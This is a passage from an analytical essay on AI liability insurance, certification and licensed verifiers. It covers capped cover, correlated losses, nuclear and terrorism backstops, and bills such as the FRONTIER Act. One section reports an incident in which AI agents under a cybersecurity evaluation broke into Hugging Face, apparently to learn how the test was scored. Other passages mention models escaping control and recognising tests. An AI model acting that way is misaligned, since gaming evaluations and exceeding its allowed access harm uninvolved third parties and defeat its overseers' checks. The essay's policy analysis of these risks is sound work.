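AIUC's founders reply that insurance keeps them honest. Kvist says that Moody's risked only its reputation when it rated mortgage securities, whereas AIUC will lose money if the agents it certifies cause large losses. The strength of this argument depends on how much AIUC would lose.

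### Who loses money if AIUC is wrong

AIUC's partner insurers pay the claims. Dattani explains that AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, like Armilla, instead of building up the capital to insure companies itself. The $15 million it raised at its launch would not have covered even one claim at the $50 million limit.

Accounts differ on how AIUC earns money from the insurance. Dattani says that the insurers will pay it based on their profit from the policies, so large losses would leave it with little or nothing. Why You Should Join says that AIUC earns a commission on the premiums, which is typically most of the revenue for insurance agents of this kind, and perhaps a bonus if claims stay low. AIUC would have much less at stake under the second arrangement.

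Suppose a careless developer pays $50,000 for certification and $100,000 a year for $10 million of cover, and has a 2.5 per cent chance of a full claim. The insurers can expect to pay out $250,000, which is $150,000 more than they charge. If AIUC keeps a 15 per cent commission, it earns $65,000 in total from the developer, before its own costs. Even if a claim also cost it a $1 million bonus on its other policies, that risk would reduce its expected earnings by only $25,000.

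If AIUC instead received a fifth of the insurers' total profit, certifying the same developer would reduce its share by an average of $30,000, still less than the $50,000 fee. AIUC would expect to lose money by certifying the developer only if it received more than a third of the profit. The founders' argument therefore depends on numbers that they did not give in the interview.

Kvist also argues that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. This could be a much stronger deterrent to leniency. In the example with the commission, if a single claim would put AIUC out of business, it would have reason to reject the developer as long as AIUC was worth more than $2.6 million. But insurers expect some claims even from careful developers, so they would be unlikely to leave after one. They might need several years of claims to tell whether AIUC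 had been lenient or unlucky.

The partner insurers have the most to lose, so they have the best reason to check AIUC's work. If they study the test results and turn down developers that look dangerous, AIUC's conflicts of interest matter less. It is therefore important for customers to know who the insurers are and how much they have agreed to pay, because an insurer that risks $25 million on a product has more reason to examine it than one that risks $250,000.

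None of this helps when a certified vendor does not buy insurance. The certificate makes a vendor eligible for cover but does not require it, and Dattani expects that many low-risk products will need testing but not insurance. If an uninsured agent causes a loss, no insurer pays, and AIUC risks only its reputation, as Moody's did. Customers therefore cannot tell from the certificate alone whether anyone has money at stake.

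### Claims, premiums and customers won

The best evidence for AIUC-1 would be that certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than similar uncertified ones. But Reuters reports that there is relatively little data on past claims for losses caused by AI. Many losses may never become insurance claims. Dattani says that small companies typically lose thousands or tens of thousands of dollars to AI failures and often absorb the cost.

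AIUC and Armilla both hope that test results can make up for the lack of past insurance claims. Insurers already know what data leaks cost, but an agent's leak rate in tests may be a poor guide to its rate in real use, where it may face far fewer attacks or much cleverer ones.

Insurance rewards safer vendors only if their premiums are noticeably lower. Why You Should Join says that safer systems get better terms from AIUC's partners, and Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* predicts that companies with poor control over their agents may face much higher premiums. Neither source gives prices. A vendor deciding whether to spend $100,000 a year on a new safeguard needs to know whether it would save $5,000 or $150,000 in premiums. If the saving is small, the vendor will add the safeguard only when the certificate requires it or customers ask for it.

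There is more evidence that the certificate appeals to vendors. CFO Dive reports that KPMG and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable have it. Why You Should Join says that certification helped Ada, which makes customer-support agents, complete a deal with one of the world's largest social media platforms. A few such deals could make the certificate worth its price to a vendor, even without an insurance discount. But Ada's deal shows only that a large customer found the certificate reassuring, and that customer might have been just as reassured if the tests had been too easy.

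## Harms larger than any guarantee and harms to people who are not users

Business customers can already buy some protection against an unauthorised refund or a leaked file. Trout notes that experts and AI companies also warn of much worse harms, including AI systems that help bioterrorists, set off a financial crash or escape their developers' control. Customers can learn little about these risks from a guarantee or an insurance policy, because the harm may be more than anyone can pay for and most of the victims may not be customers.

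### What a capped policy leaves out

Suppose an AI disaster would do $100 billion of harm. A careful developer has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing it in any year, and a careless one has a 0.1 per cent chance. The careful developer's expected harm is $10 million a year and the careless one's is $100 million. An insurer that knew these risks and covered the full $100 billion would charge the careless developer at least $90 million a year more, and anyone who saw the two premiums would know which developer was safer.

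If the policy pays at most $500 million, the expected payout is $50,000 a year for the careful developer and $500,000 for the careless one. The difference is $450,000, so the premium reflects only half a per cent of the difference in expected harm. That share equals the coverage limit divided by the size of the harm. The table shows the share for other limits.

| Coverage limit | Expected payout, careful developer | Expected payout, careless developer | Difference | Share of the $90 million |
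|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million (Armilla's maximum) | $2,500 | $25,000 | $22,500 | 0.025% |
| $50 million (the most AIUC markets) | $5,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 | 0.05% |
| $500 million | $50,000 | $500,000 | $450,000 | 0.5% |
| $20 billion | $2 million | $20 million | $18 million | 20% |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $100 million | $90 million | 100% |

In practice nobody would notice a difference of $450,000. Trout spoke to insurers and concluded that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes would cost about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, because the risk is so uncertain. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit. At 6 to 10 per cent, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, and an insurer could easily misjudge the price by more than $450,000.

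The premium also gives the careless developer little reason to improve. If that developer could become as safe as the careful one by spending $5 million a year on security, it would prevent an average of $90 million of harm but save only $450,000 in premiums.

The insurable layer is the part of possible losses that private capital can pay for. Weil expects competition to keep prices accurate within this layer, because an insurer that charges too little loses money. For losses above it, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Trout puts the top of the layer at roughly $20 billion for a single company, which would have to combine several very large policies to reach it. AI developers could probably buy much less, since Trout expects the supply of catastrophe cover to fail somewhere beyond $500 million. Existing policies also almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm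 and the failure of critical infrastructure, so some of the worst disasters would not be covered even up to the limit.

### Why developers will not buy the cover unasked

A developer with $2 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent annual chance of causing the $100 billion disaster would lose an average of only $2 million a year by going uninsured. Full cover, if anyone sold it, would cost at least $100 million a year. Nearly all of the benefit would go to the victims, so the developer has no reason of its own to buy the cover. Weil and Trout both conclude that developers will carry it only if the law requires it.

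Richer developers have more to lose. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion claim but that many AI start-ups could not, although the largest start-ups have grown a great deal since. Trout therefore doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem. He guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because the race for market share and overconfidence matter more.

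If a developer with $50 billion caused a $100 billion disaster, it could pay for only half the harm. The prospect of losing $50 billion would give it a serious reason to take care, but would not help users tell safe developers from careless ones, since a careless company can be just as rich.

Insurers can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. Trout reports that all US property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion in 2023 to absorb losses beyond those they had planned for. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 15 times that amount, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more.

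### Losses that strike many customers at once

An insurer can also run out of money when no single claim is very large. Suppose it has $200 million, including the year's premiums, and covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each. Each business has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim, so the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. It can pay up to 20 claims, and if the failures are independent, the chance of more than that is below one in 500.

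If all 1,000 businesses use the same model, one flaw might make them all fail together. If the chance of this is 1 per cent a year, claims still average $100 million a year, but they arrive all at once and total $10 billion. The insurer can then pay two cents in the dollar. Its expected payout is only $2 million a year, because it cannot lose more than it has. It could therefore charge far too little for this cover and still make a profit in 99 years out of 100. Customers who took the low price as a sign of safety would overestimate both the developer's safety and the insurer's ability to pay.

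AI systems often share components. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* lists model versions, software libraries, datasets and cloud regions, and a fault in any of these could cause claims across an insurer's whole portfolio, even if the insurer had priced each customer's risk correctly. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike similarly caused losses at many companies at once. Trout estimates that it cost tens of billions of dollars worldwide, of which insurers paid between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

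Regulators try to stop insurers from taking on more than they can pay. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence. This requirement covers a disaster with a 1 per cent yearly chance, if someone has noticed that the claims would arrive at the same time. It does not cover the $100 billion disaster, because the chance of that is only 0.1 per cent even at the careless developer.

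To stay solvent, insurers set lower limits for failures that could affect many customers, or cap what they will pay for all such claims combined. A customer who sees a $10 million limit may not realise that less could be available if the same failure affects many others.

### When the victim is not a customer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation. No customer had deployed the agents, so a guarantee to OpenAI's customers would have paid nothing, whatever its limit.

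Customers could still treat the break-in as a warning about their own risk, because a company that fails to contain its agents during a test may also be careless with the agents it sells. But they can draw this conclusion only after an incident, and it matters to them only to the extent that the two risks are correlated. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters may reasonably decide that the break-in doesn't change their own risk.

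Even users who fear AI disasters have little reason to pay to prevent them. Suppose 10 million people could each pay $10 more a year for a safer system and together prevent $2 billion of harm, spread evenly over 100 million people including themselves. If they all paid, each would be $10 better off. But a single user's $10 prevents only $200 of harm, and that user's share of it is a tiny fraction of a cent. Each user is better off letting others pay, even when they know exactly which system is safer.

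Liability can give some customers a reason to care about harm to outsiders. If a business expects to pay $30 of every $100 of harm that its AI agents do to outsiders, it should be willing to spend up to $30 to prevent that harm. It may then want a certificate or an insurance policy that covers outsiders. In the Hugging Face case, no customer was running the agents, so any legal pressure has to fall on the developer.

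### How a trusted signal can increase harm

A certificate that makes each use of an AI system safer may still increase total harm, because people use a system more when they trust it. Suppose a system is used a million times a year and each use does an average of 10 cents of harm to people who don't use it, for a total of $100,000. The developer then reduces the harm to 5 cents per use and earns a certificate, and use triples. Total harm rises to $150,000. It would have fallen only if use had less than doubled.

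The result also depends on where the extra 2 million uses come from. If people would otherwise have used a rival system that does 10 cents of harm each time, switching reduces harm. In this example, total harm falls as long as more than a quarter of the new uses come from such rivals. Erlei and colleagues' experiment is mildly encouraging on this point, because accuracy scores steered people away from bad AI systems without making them use AI more. In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, however, insurance increased the number of firms using AI by about 13 per cent, so the harm per firm would have had to fall by about 11 per cent to keep the total the same.

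The extra use can be worthwhile even if it causes more harm. If each use were worth $1 to the user, 2 million more uses would bring $2 million in benefits against $50,000 in extra harm. But the users would get the benefits, while outsiders would bear the harm.

If a developer had to insure against harm to outsiders, premiums that rise with the scale of its business could restrain this growth. But the premiums would reflect only harm within the coverage limit, so they would do little to limit growth in the risk of a $100 billion disaster.

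### Whether preventing small losses also prevents disasters

Weil responds to the problem of size by arguing that insurers can make disasters less likely without pricing them. Developers can reduce insurable losses by protecting their models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do. Weil argues that largely the same precautions guard against catastrophe. He cites the Hugging Face break-in, which involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, both of which would also play a part in the gravest scenarios.

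This is plausible for precautions that pay for themselves. If stronger containment costs $5 million a year and reduces insured losses by an average of $8 million, an insurer has good reason to demand it, and the lower risk of disaster comes at no extra cost. But suppose a further $5 million precaution works mainly against disasters. As in the earlier example, it might prevent $90 million of expected harm while reducing insured losses by only $450,000. Neither the insurer nor the developer would gain by paying for it.

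The overlap also depends on which losses the policy covers. A developer can cut its insured losses by checking refunds more carefully or filtering out copyrighted text, but neither would stop a model from escaping. Insurers can even reduce their payouts in ways that make people less safe. Trout writes that after a cyberattack, insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company is then less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less likely to learn from the attack.

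In the pollution studies Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful and at best helped a little. Insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seemed to reduce them. Insurers' results with small losses are therefore a poor guide to what they can do about large ones.

### Whether a specialised insurer could do more

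Trout is more hopeful, concluding from the same research that insurers can do the most good on catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Developers' other reasons to prevent these catastrophes are weak, and an insurer that could lose a lot of money has to study the risk before any claims arrive.

Trout does not expect this to happen without a law. The law would require the few most advanced developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. They could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Developers might then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Failing that, the government could make existing insurers set up a joint pool. Either way, one specialised insurer would probably cover all the leading developers and could employ experts to study them.

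Nuclear power is the best precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs engineers, inspects power stations and charges more for those it considers riskier. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. Later evidence showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

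But the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 happened even though this pool already insured plant owners against harm to the public. Trout concedes this and gives more credit to the safety institute and the mutual insurer that the industry set up afterwards. Plants also faced government inspectors who could revoke their licences, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement was due to insurers. Insurers have also done badly with dangers they had not thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

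A $2 billion policy would still reflect little of a $100 billion risk. In the example, making the careless developer as safe as the careful one would save the insurer an average of $1.8 million a year, which might not pay for a large team of inspectors. A $2 billion disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year would cost the insurer an average of $20 million a year, so it would have far more reason to try to prevent that. It might spend more than these averages suggest if a single claim could ruin it, and Trout thinks that fear of ruin makes insurers more careful. Any precautions it demanded for this reason might also help against larger disasters, as Weil argues.

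Users would learn little from seeing that a developer had this insurance, since every leading developer would have to buy it. They could learn more from the insurer's findings. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, which could reveal concerns about disasters too large to affect the premium.

### The nuclear industry's shared pool

No single insurance policy is large enough to cover a disaster, so several proposals spread the cost more widely. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for American nuclear power, and Congress has extended it to the end of 2065. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) lists the current amounts.

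| Layer | Who pays the victims | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million for each site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident at any of them | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 per cent more, or about $750 million in all |
| Anything beyond | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

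The total is a little over $16 billion, or about 16 per cent of the harm in the $100 billion example. The industry has not needed anywhere near that much. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of what was then available in the first layer alone.

Only the first layer gives an observer much information about a particular plant. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, and insurers can raise it based on their inspections. In the second layer, every owner owes the same maximum per reactor and nobody pays until an accident happens, so an owner's commitment doesn't show how careful that owner is.

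There are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear reactors, so each developer would have to promise much more to a shared compensation pool. Six developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion to match the second layer of the nuclear pool. The pool would give victims a better chance of compensation, but all six developers could advertise it, so it wouldn't help users tell which of them are safer.

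### Making developers liable for one another

Weil discusses shared residual liability for AI, under which frontier developers would split any damages from a catastrophe that the developer responsible could not pay. Suppose a developer with $10 billion did $100 billion of harm, and five others had to split the remaining $90 billion equally. Each would pay $18 billion, if it had that much. Developers would then have a strong reason to watch their rivals, and they understand the technology better than most outsiders do.

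The nuclear industry's history suggests that shared liability may not be enough to make companies police one another effectively. Reactor owners became liable for one another's accidents in 1975, but Trout notes that they did not create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. That body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and grades their owners. The industry's mutual insurer sells only to the Institute's members and uses the Institute's inspections to set premiums.

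If AI developers shared liability, set up a similar body and published its grades, users would have some reason to trust a good grade, because the rivals who gave it would have to pay if it were wrong. But companies that share a reputation may prefer to keep bad news quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly. AI developers might likewise correct a careless rival in private while assuring the public that the whole industry was safe.

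### A government backstop

A government can also promise to pay part of the losses that insurers cannot bear, as the United States did for terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism from their policies or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover. Construction projects stalled because bank loans often require such insurance. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act brought insurers back by having the government share the cost of extreme attacks. It limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, though Weil notes that Congress could choose a different cap for another danger.

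The federal terrorism insurance programme expires in 2027 unless Congress renews it. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 (Legal Newsline, 2026, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The House bill would also raise the minimum loss at which certain attacks qualify, from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). As of 29 September, both bills were seven-year extensions but still differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The programme has never had a claim, so nobody knows how well it would work.

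An AI backstop could make larger guarantees possible and make customers more confident that someone would pay. But customers would learn less from an insurer's decision. Suppose an insurer sells a developer $10 billion of cover and the government pays everything above $2 billion. In the $100 billion example, the gap between the insurer's expected payouts for the careful and careless developers falls from $9 million to $1.8 million. The government could charge for its share according to risk, but Trout points out that TRIA charges an essentially flat rate, and only after an attack. Trout also cites evidence that the programme has made American insurers less careful than those in countries with similar schemes.

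*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* proposes a stricter design. The government would pay only for losses above a high threshold from rare failures that hit the whole industry. Companies would have to meet basic safety requirements to qualify, bear part of even the largest losses, and pay into the scheme according to their record. Investigators would have to establish the cause of a disaster and publish a summary. Users could learn something if a developer failed to qualify, but not which qualified developer was safest.

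### Damages for near misses

The approaches above are meant to secure enough money to pay for a disaster. Weil has also proposed making developers pay when they nearly cause one. If a developer's carelessness did limited harm but could easily have led to catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages based on the risk the developer had taken. The developer is much more likely to be able to pay at that point than after a catastrophe.

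Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as the $100 billion disaster. The careful developer then has a 1 per cent chance of a near miss each year and the careless developer a 10 per cent chance. If a court awards $1 billion for each near miss, their expected payments are $10 million and $100 million a year. The difference is $90 million, the same as the difference in expected harm, although no developer has to pay more than $1 billion at once.

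Courts would have to judge how close a developer had come to disaster and how bad the disaster would have been, and experts could dispute both for years. Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. If only half of near misses came to light, the award for each of those would have to be $2 billion to have the same effect.

Users who waited for court judgments would be slow to learn which developer was careful, because even the careless one has a 73 per cent chance of going three years without a near miss, compared with 97 per cent for the careful one. An insurer that inspected both could tell users sooner, if the law let it cover these damages. It would charge the careless developer at least $90 million more for $1 billion of cover, so the price would reflect the full difference in risk. But $1 billion is already more than Trout expects insurers to offer AI developers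 willingly.

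## Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

Developers have little reason of their own to prevent disasters that hurt outsiders, and customers have little reason to demand that they do. Lawmakers could change this by giving third-party checks legal force. Most American proposals would use independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. Weil would instead require developers to buy insurance and have the insurers check them.

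### How licensed verification would work

The idea grew out of "regulatory markets", which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes these as a system in which a government sets targets for AI companies and makes them hire private regulators to show that they meet those targets. Competition should push the regulators to find better ways to detect unsafe behaviour. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls private governance and likens to bank supervision. According to Weil, a non-profit called Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

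In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses IVOs. The IVOs work out technical criteria and certify AI models that meet them. Developers choose whether to apply, and those that pass receive a "gold standard" seal. The state may also offer them some protection from lawsuits. A model that falls below the standard loses its certificate, and an IVO that loses its independence from the industry loses its licence.

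Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than the companies they regulate, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. For this reason, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation favours licensing verifiers over writing technical standards into law. But whoever designs the tests also helps to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the technical work is not fully separate from the policy decision.

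### What the laws and bills provide

Connecticut has gone furthest. Its consumer protection department will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 and may approve up to five IVOs (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-100*, 2026). The pilot replaces a similar one in SB 5, the state's broader AI law (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026). Each IVO proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, so two Connecticut certificates could mean quite different things.

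If someone sues a developer over an injury or property damage, the developer can offer its certificate as evidence, provided that the certificate covers that kind of harm. The developer may still lose. It cannot use the certificate if the state brings the case, or if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make changes that the IVO required. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, when few such lawsuits are likely to have finished.

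The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make verification compulsory for developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report. An IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model or its use.

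The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A model could therefore pass even if it posed a substantial risk. For example, a model with a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm has an expected harm of $10 billion, but it might pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion.

Six members of Congress from both parties sponsored the bill in July 2026. It was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk auditing and verification duties on developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Connecticut's pilot might survive because developers would join it voluntarily.

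California's SB 813 offered developers the largest legal reward. Weil explains that it would have shielded them from tort lawsuits by people they harmed, if the developers met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in 2026, although California enacted separate standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs) that September. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach.

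| Measure | Status | Who chooses and pays the verifier | What a good result earns in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | Starts in October 2027 | The developer applies to an approved IVO; the law leaves payment open | Evidence the developer can use in some private lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee in early September 2026 | The developer hires a licensed IVO; the section on IVOs leaves payment open | The sponsors' summary lists no protection for developers |
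| California's SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | Typically the developer, according to Weil | A shield from tort liability |
| Virginia's study | Ordered | Undecided | Undecided |

### What a legal reward does to the signal

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a certificate is worth having if it helps in court, even if few customers understand it. But protection from lawsuits is worth most to the developers who expect to lose the most lawsuits, and they are likely to be the careless ones.

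Suppose certification costs $1 million a year. A safe developer has a 90 per cent chance of passing and expects lawsuits to cost it $1 million a year. A careless developer has a 30 per cent chance of passing and expects lawsuits to cost it $5 million a year. The table shows what each can expect to gain by applying, before subtracting the cost of certification.

| What the certificate brings | Safe developer's expected gain | Careless developer's expected gain | Who applies |
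|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million from customers | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | Only the safe one |
| $2 million from customers and full protection from lawsuits | $2.7 million | $2.1 million | Both |
| Full protection from lawsuits, but nothing from customers | $0.9 million | $1.5 million | Only the careless one |
| $2 million from customers and a 10 per cent cut in lawsuit costs | $1.89 million | $0.75 million | Only the safe one |

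In the third case, a certificate would be a sign of carelessness. A modest reward like Connecticut's is less likely to have this effect, especially since reckless developers cannot use it, but it also gives developers less reason to apply.

Weil adds that a shield gives developers less reason to do more than the certifier requires. Without one, they have a reason to adopt any safeguard that saves more in lawsuits than it costs. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 and would prevent $500,000 of harm that the developer would otherwise have to pay for, but the certifier does not require it. A fully shielded developer would save nothing by adopting it. If the certificate cut liability by only 10 per cent, the developer would still save $450,000 in lawsuit costs.

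If verification were compulsory, every very large developer would have an IVO, so customers would have to compare the published summaries. IVOs might apply different standards.

### Whether developers would choose lenient verifiers

Weil's main objection to IVOs is that developers would usually choose and pay them, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies. A strict IVO could lose developers to a more lenient rival, so competition would lower standards.

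Supporters answer that the government can revoke a lenient IVO's licence, and Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for including this power. The bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke the licence if it found that models the IVO had verified did not meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which would give it good reason to report what it found.

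How well this threat works depends on how likely the government is to notice leniency. Suppose an IVO makes $2 million a year from a careless client that would leave if the IVO were strict, and its licence is worth $50 million to it. The threat works if being lenient gives the IVO more than a 4 per cent chance of losing its licence each year. If only a disaster would expose the leniency, and the chance of one is 0.1 per cent a year, the IVO's expected loss is only $50,000 a year.

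The government therefore has to detect lenient assessments before anything goes wrong. The bill would let the Commerce Department order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, like the rechecks in Gujarat, but it does not require random or regular ones. Weil doubts that governments could police IVOs well. Governments would need officials who could second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies, and a government with such officials would have less reason to outsource the work. This is a serious problem, but checking a sample takes fewer experts than assessing every developer.

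The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model, but only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they could show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct was the cause. Without this immunity, firms might refuse to become IVOs for fear that one lawsuit would ruin them. But with it, an IVO that was merely negligent would risk its licence and reputation without having to compensate anyone.

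### How to pay private regulators

Bova and colleagues modelled how a government could pay private regulators to look hard for unsafe companies. In their model, 50 regulators oversee 50 AI companies, which race to bring new capabilities to market. Unsafe companies move faster but risk a disaster. A regulator can spend 1 unit on good testing, which catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, or spend nothing and catch none. Companies see the regulator's choice before deciding whether to be safe. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

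The researchers compared two ways of paying the regulator. A bounty pays the regulator 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment gives it 1.2 upfront, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company.

Once companies behaved safely, a good regulator could not earn a bounty and lost the 1 it had spent on testing, as with the bonuses in Alalawi and colleagues' model. Regulators therefore stopped testing, and companies became unsafe. A larger bounty would not solve this. With the vigilant payment, a good regulator keeps 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while one that does no testing loses its payment when it fails to catch unsafe companies.

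Vigilant payments reduced unsafe behaviour but did not eliminate it. When companies were safe whatever the regulator did, a regulator could skip testing and still keep the full payment of 1.2, so testing declined and unsafe companies returned. Regulators also tended not to invest where good testing would not deter companies. A regulator that had to catch two unsafe rivals, with a 60 per cent chance of catching each, would keep its payment only 36 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.43, which is less than the cost of testing.

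Bova and colleagues see some benefit in this, because society may be better off letting companies move fast when the risk is low and safety slows them a lot. In their model, a government regulator with the same 60 per cent detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour but also slowed more companies unnecessarily. They add that unnecessary delay matters less when AI could do great harm to outsiders, which would justify larger payments.

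The model leaves out Weil's main worry, that companies might switch to a more lenient regulator. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real companies would probably pay more to regulators they expected to be favourable. The model also assumes that the government discovers every unsafe company that a regulator misses. This might be realistic for a chatbot that often leaks data, but it is much less so for a small chance of disaster.

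The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences works somewhat like a vigilant payment, since an IVO could lose its licence for missing a problem but not for reporting one. Both depend on the ability to discover what the verifier missed.

### Putting an insurer in the verifier's place

Weil would make frontier developers carry liability insurance and let the insurers check them. An insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an independent firm to assess developers. The firm would then answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. Developers would get no immunity from lawsuits. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to include this.

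Suppose a developer must carry $500 million of insurance. A careful developer has a 0.4 per cent chance of a full claim each year and a careless one has a 2 per cent chance, so their expected claims are $2 million and $10 million a year respectively. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for a careful one and charges it $3 million loses an average of $7 million a year. In the earlier example, a lenient IVO made $2 million a year from the same kind of mistake.

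Insurance could also keep up with changes in a developer's models. In Weil's plan, each policy would last a year and cover the whole company. A major new training run, a decision to publish a model's weights or an unexpected new capability would make the insurer reassess the risk and the premium.

As with any capped policy, the insurer would have little reason to worry about losses far above the limit. Weil would keep some public oversight for those losses.

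### Objections to compulsory insurance

Insurers have little data on losses caused by AI and none on AI catastrophes. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and that they insured satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses. They could base premiums on the computing power used to train a model, its safety test results and how widely the developer deploys it. They would charge more where evidence was limited, which would encourage developers to make their systems easier to evaluate.

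Insurers could use a developer's computing power and scale to estimate how much harm it might do, but to judge how careful it is, they would have to rely largely on the same kinds of safety tests as IVOs, including some that a model may recognise as tests. An insurer with money at stake has a reason to look for better evidence but may not find any.

Insurers also compete for customers, and Trout notes that some have charged too little to win market share. Weil expects losses to correct this, but that could take a long time. The insurer that undercharged the careless developer in the example has a 90 per cent chance of going five years without a claim. By then it would have collected $15 million in premiums, and its managers might think they had judged the risk well.

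Weil argues that the government would not need AI expertise to oversee insurers, because it would only have to set the minimum cover and enforce the usual rules on solvency and conduct. This seems optimistic, because whether an insurer can pay its claims depends partly on how likely one flaw is to affect many of its customers at once. A government that could not judge an IVO's work might also struggle to judge that likelihood.

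Compulsory insurance could also be too expensive for smaller developers. Trout estimates that $500 million of catastrophe cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's lower tier applies to developers that, over three years, earn more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI. A company that only just qualified for this tier would have to pay two to three times its average annual revenue for that insurance, while one that only just counted as very large would pay 2 to 3 per cent of its revenue.

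Weil argues that the system is working if a company has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the company's own risk. But if insurers charge more mainly because they are uncertain about the risk, a careful newcomer may have to stop while a careless company with more money carries on.

The law could require insurance only from very large developers, as the bill does with IVOs. An earlier draft would have required IVOs for more companies. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that that draft covered large frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defined these as developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A high threshold spares smaller companies the expense, but they are also the least able to compensate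 their victims without insurance.
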